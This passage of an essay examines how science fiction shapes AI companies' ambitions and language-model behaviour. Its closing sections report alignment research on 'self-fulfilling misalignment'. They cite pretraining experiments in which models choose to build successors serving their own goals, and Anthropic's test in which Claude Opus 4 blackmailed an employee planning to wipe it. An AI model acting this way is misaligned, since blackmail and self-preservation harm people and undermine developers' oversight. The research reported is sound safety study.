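Gibson's fiction has been adapted for the screen less often. *Johnny Mnemonic* became a film in 1995, and Amazon's version of *The Peripheral* ran for one season in 2022. *Here's Our First Look At Apple TV's Neuromancer Adaptation* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that Apple will release a series based on *Neuromancer* on 22 January 2027. If the American experiments are a guide, the series will give a large audience a new image of AI, Wintermute, but will do little to change their attitudes unless the news reminds them of it. Researchers could test this by surveying the same people before and after the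 release, though they would still have to account for who chose to watch.

*Accelerando* reaches new readers through reading lists. Mental Floss's *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) puts it first, ahead of novels by Vinge and Greg Egan, and includes nothing by Asimov or Gibson. The article came out in July, days after Sam Altman said we are now in the Singularity, and opens with his remark. It introduces the books as visions of a future that Altman says has already arrived, but adds that experts dispute this. Readers who use *Accelerando* as a guide to 2026 will recognise Manfred's software agents, but the novel's uploaded lobsters may still be some way off.

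## Fiction as a plan for AI companies and as training text for their models

Stross worries about the few people who can bring about the futures they find in films and novels. In his talk *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023), given at a conference in Stuttgart that November, he said that science-fiction writers are "terrible guides to the future", which matters because billionaires have been listening to them. Werdmuller (2023), in a piece of the same title, quotes Stross's "heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. A month after the talk, Stross made the same case in Scientific American, urging technology billionaires to stop turning the stories of their childhoods into reality.

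The title of the talk comes from a joke that Alex Blechman, a writer and game designer, posted on Twitter in 2021. In the joke, a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning, but a technology company misses the point and proudly announces that it has built it from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

### Stross's argument

The article and the talk together give an argument with four premises:

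1. Today's technology billionaires grew up on science fiction published 30 to 50 years ago.
2. Its authors were entertainers who recycled one another's ideas, including elitism, eugenics and frontier colonialism, and were not trying to forecast anything.
3. The billionaires took these stories for plans, even when the authors meant them as warnings.
4. They have the money to carry out the plans, more than half a trillion dollars between five of them.

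Stross concludes that everyone else is "trapped in the passenger seat". Nobody seriously disputes the fourth premise, but the third combines two complaints. Willison (2023) quotes the first as it appeared in the talk, that rich men read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, accepts that this happens. Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* as a warning about the bond traders of the 1980s, and many fans asked him how to become one. But Smith notes that Stross then makes a very different argument, and much of the article is about the bad politics of the old stories themselves. This second complaint doesn't depend on readers misunderstanding the stories, since a billionaire who wants to colonise space after reading a story that celebrates bold men who do so has understood it correctly.

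The examples in the article don't fit the joke closely either. Jeff Bezos's orbital habitats come from the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans from the 1970s, not from a novel. Peter Thiel funds AI research, but Stross doesn't connect this with any story. Only Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, a virtual world on which he had spent $10 billion, comes from a named dystopia, Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*.

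### TESCREAL

According to the blog Turn and Work, Stross also blamed an ideology in the talk that he said came from "an uncritical reading of the bad science fiction of decades past". The ideology is called TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds with technology, and Extropians also want uploading and space colonies. Singularitarians expect the Singularity, and cosmists want our descendants to spread through the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists try to give great weight to people who will live in the far future.

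Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that this bundle of beliefs drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work. They trace the bundle's values to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, AI developers still hold many of the eugenicists' prejudices, build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and use talk of "safety" to avoid being held responsible. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their complaint that AGI has "undefined" applications. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

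That last complaint is the most persuasive part, and it holds whether or not the inventors were influenced by eugenics. An engineer can test a bridge against the load it has to carry, but a general-purpose machine is hard to test because nobody can list everything it has to do.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It doesn't predict what somebody will do. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect machines to improve themselves, but Kurzweil looks forward to it and Yudkowsky wants to stop people from building such machines. The label is also weak support for Stross's claim about fiction. Gebru and Torres start their account with eugenics, and cosmism goes back to the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov. Stross took ideas from the Extropians and put them into novels, so in his case the ideology came before the fiction.

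### What the leaders have read

*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects what heads of technology companies have said about their reading. Their favourite author is Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist whose Culture novels are set in a society that has no money or compulsory work and is run by superhuman machines called Minds.

| Leader | Fiction he has praised | What he has visibly done with it |
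|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Banks, Robert Heinlein, Kim Stanley Robinson | Named rocket-landing barges and his family office after things in Banks |
| Jeff Bezos | Banks | Tried to make a television series |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Banks's *The Player of Games* | Chose it for his public reading list |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Banks | Called the Culture the best picture of a future with AGI |
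| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | *The Player of Games* | Discussed it in an essay on AI's benefits |
| Peter Thiel | Asimov, Heinlein, Stephenson, J. R. R. Tolkien | Co-founded a company, Palantir, with a name from Tolkien |

Boucher and McAvan's abstract includes Sam Altman among those who have said they like Banks, but in the paper itself only commentators connect him with Banks. Asimov appears once in the table, and Gibson and Stross do not appear. Better Living Through Beowulf's *Tech Bros Stuck in Sci-Fi Childhood* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* that gives Asimov a larger role, alongside Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke.

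So the first premise is largely true, though the fiction is often more recent and more left-wing than Stross suggests. Decisions that the reading changed are much harder to find. Naming a barge after a ship in a novel, for example, doesn't affect how a rocket lands on it. Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk told the US Secretary of War and senior Pentagon officials that he wanted "to make Star Trek real", but they buy rockets, so the remark is weak evidence that fiction guided his decisions.

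The film *Her* (2013) may well have affected how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to sound, which is a much smaller decision than whether to build it. Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an AI in the film, said in May 2024 that Altman had asked her to be a voice of ChatGPT and that she had refused. Altman had posted "her" on the day OpenAI demonstrated a new talking version. OpenAI said that the voice was another actress's and that it had not meant to imitate Johansson.

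### Misreading, or business?

Boucher and McAvan think the leaders misread Banks, and that their economic position encourages the misreading. In their account, the novels supply ready-made images that a company can use to justify itself, and executives are not simply trying to turn fiction into fact. For example, Banks's Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, that does ugly things for good ends. A company can similarly present job losses as necessary for an age of plenty.

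*The Player of Games* is a fair test of this reading. The Minds manipulate a champion player into visiting a cruel empire that uses a game to decide who rules. He plays so well that the emperor tries to kill him and dies in the attempt, and the empire collapses. Amodei takes the book to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. His reading is true of the game but leaves out the manipulation, which is a serious omission for someone building powerful AI. Still, this is not a case of the Torment Nexus, because Banks himself preferred the Culture to its rivals, so a reader who wants to live there hasn't mistaken a warning for a plan.

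Boucher and McAvan's evidence is weaker elsewhere. They infer from the name alone of Musk's family office, Excession, that he sees himself as a superior intellect beyond current morality. Virtual reality fits their theory better. In its introduction to Ali Rıza Taşkale's *Aeon* essay, Longreads observes that companies used novels such as *Neuromancer* and *Snow Crash* to advertise the technology and left out the novels' criticisms of it.

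The writer Ted Chiang has suggested that the influence runs from business to imagination. When Silicon Valley tries to picture superintelligence, he says in a remark quoted in The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026), "what it comes up with is no-holds-barred capitalism". On this view, the companies' ambitions can be explained without fiction. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and anyone who could sell such systems would want to. Facebook depended on phones made by Apple and Google, so it had reason to want the next device for itself even if Stephenson had never written *Snow Crash*. In *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (2026), Wang and Farrell likewise say that Silicon Valley "likes to dress its ambitions" in the science fiction of Asimov and Clarke.

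HackerNoon's *The trouble with blaming sci-fi for Silicon Valley's obsessions* objects that nobody in the local supermarket is talking about living on Mars. This objection is weaker, because Stross's complaint is that the shoppers don't get a say.

Profit explains the present spending very well, but it is a weaker explanation for the founding of DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, when neither had anything to sell and most investors thought AGI was fantasy. Hassabis calls the Culture novels "formative", and they may have helped him take AGI seriously so early. But Good, Moravec and Vinge had all argued for it in non-fiction by then, and no one has shown that the novels had an influence those arguments could not have had.

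### Altman's version of the Singularity

Altman uses the word "singularity" more than any other head of an AI company, and he has used it in at least two senses. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He said it could be about the simulation hypothesis or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. Stross had made a similar joke in *Accelerando*, where nobody is sure when the Singularity took place.

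Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Yudkowsky had used "event horizon" to name the prediction barrier, but Altman forecast that AI would probably produce new insights in 2026 and that robots might do useful tasks in the physical world in 2027. He called AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In his account, people get used to each wonder and ask for the next, while they go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. His Singularity has accelerating change and the beginnings of Good's loop but hardly any prediction barrier.

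That is closer to the gradual change in Gibson's later novels than to anything in Vinge, though without the catastrophe. It is also convenient for a company that wants the public to stay calm and keep buying. In 2026 he claimed first to be in the Singularity and then to be on the eve of it, which suggests he is still unsure whether it has begun.

### Text that teaches a model how an AI behaves

Fiction can also affect AI through the text used to train it, even if no executive has read the stories. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to behave as they want. Pretraining text includes many stories in which machines lie and seize power. When told that it is an AI, a model trained on these stories might predict that an AI would lie, and then lie itself. The researcher Alex Turner called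 this "self-fulfilling misalignment". Misalignment is the usual term for an AI acting against its developers' intentions.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small language models from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text with documents about AI removed, including any that mentioned villains such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about one per cent artificial documents, which showed AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

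The researchers then put each model in thousands of imaginary situations and had it choose between a good action and a tempting bad one. One situation comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In it, the model has to design its own successor, as in Good's loop, and choose whether the successor will pursue the developers' goals or the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

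| Pretraining text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations | Covered situations, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(For the last column, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

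Good examples had a large, lasting effect. The effect of the bad examples is harder to interpret, because a model that chose at random would score 50 per cent. A rise from 45 to 51 per cent could mean that the model's choices had become more random rather than that it had become more inclined to behave badly. After further training, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that its trainers wanted to remove.

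The result was clearer when Tice and colleagues saved the bad examples for the last one per cent of pretraining. The model then chose badly 74 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent in situations the documents hadn't covered. After further training it still chose badly 43 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. So descriptions of AI can make a model behave worse. But the added documents included research papers, news reports and textbook chapters as well as science fiction, and the filter removed both fact and fiction.

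The same team also tried stories alone. They took 5,219 out-of-copyright works and added a kindly AI to each, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a loyal artificial companion. They also used 28,872 stories about a virtuous being known only by a special symbol. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about good behaviour. The rewritten books average about 170,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them about plot and scenery, whereas the documents average about 740 and each focus on one decision. The documents also resembled the test questions, which gave them an advantage over the stories.

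### Anthropic's stories for Claude

Anthropic had more success with stories. Its researchers were trying to correct a tendency to blackmail, which had appeared in an invented scenario where an AI reads a company's emails and learns that an employee who is having an affair is about to wipe it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96 per cent of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

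In the technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame a gap in the company's safety training. That training consisted largely of conversations, so a model that had to act by itself fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. They think the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude.

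They add that the model "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica reported this under the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The name test supports the view that behaviour depends on which character the model is playing, but it doesn't show where the model learned that character. Newspaper columns, forum arguments and papers on AI safety also describe machines that resist being switched off.

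The researchers then used fiction as a remedy. They had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were plainly fictional and not aimed at the test scenarios. After training on 14 million tokens of them, a model misbehaved significantly less than one without this training. In a further experiment, adding about 12,000 stories in which characters set boundaries and stay calm in awkward conversations reduced the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with training on other documents alone. Training on a large collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 per cent to 19.

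Conversations in which Claude advised people with moral dilemmas were a more efficient treatment than stories. Three million tokens of them worked as well as a much larger set of examples close to the test. Showing an AI's reasoning also helped more than showing good conduct alone. Examples in which an AI declined to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 per cent to 15, while examples in which it also thought through its values reduced it to 3. Kutasov and colleagues think stories help partly because a narrator can explain why a character acts as it does.

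The experiment with stories alone comes closest to isolating fiction from other writing, but it compares adding stories with adding no text. Essays containing the same lessons might have worked equally well. Even if stories help fix the problem, that doesn't show that old science fiction caused it. To test that, researchers would have to train two models on the same data, including news, essays and research papers about AI, but remove all science fiction from one model's data.

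Even if the old stories are partly responsible, removing them from the training text may not be the best solution. SciFi-Benchmark showed that a language model can know these plots well and still usually recognise the machines' bad decisions as bad. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing text about AI. Many of those examples showed an AI considering a bad action before rejecting it.

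None of these studies tested Asimov, Gibson or Stross separately. If models learn from reasons as well as actions, the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" are a questionable example, because they ruin careers for the good of humanity and refuse to explain why. Asimov's obedient robots might otherwise seem the safest characters to train a model on, and Gibson's Wintermute, which murders a child, the worst.
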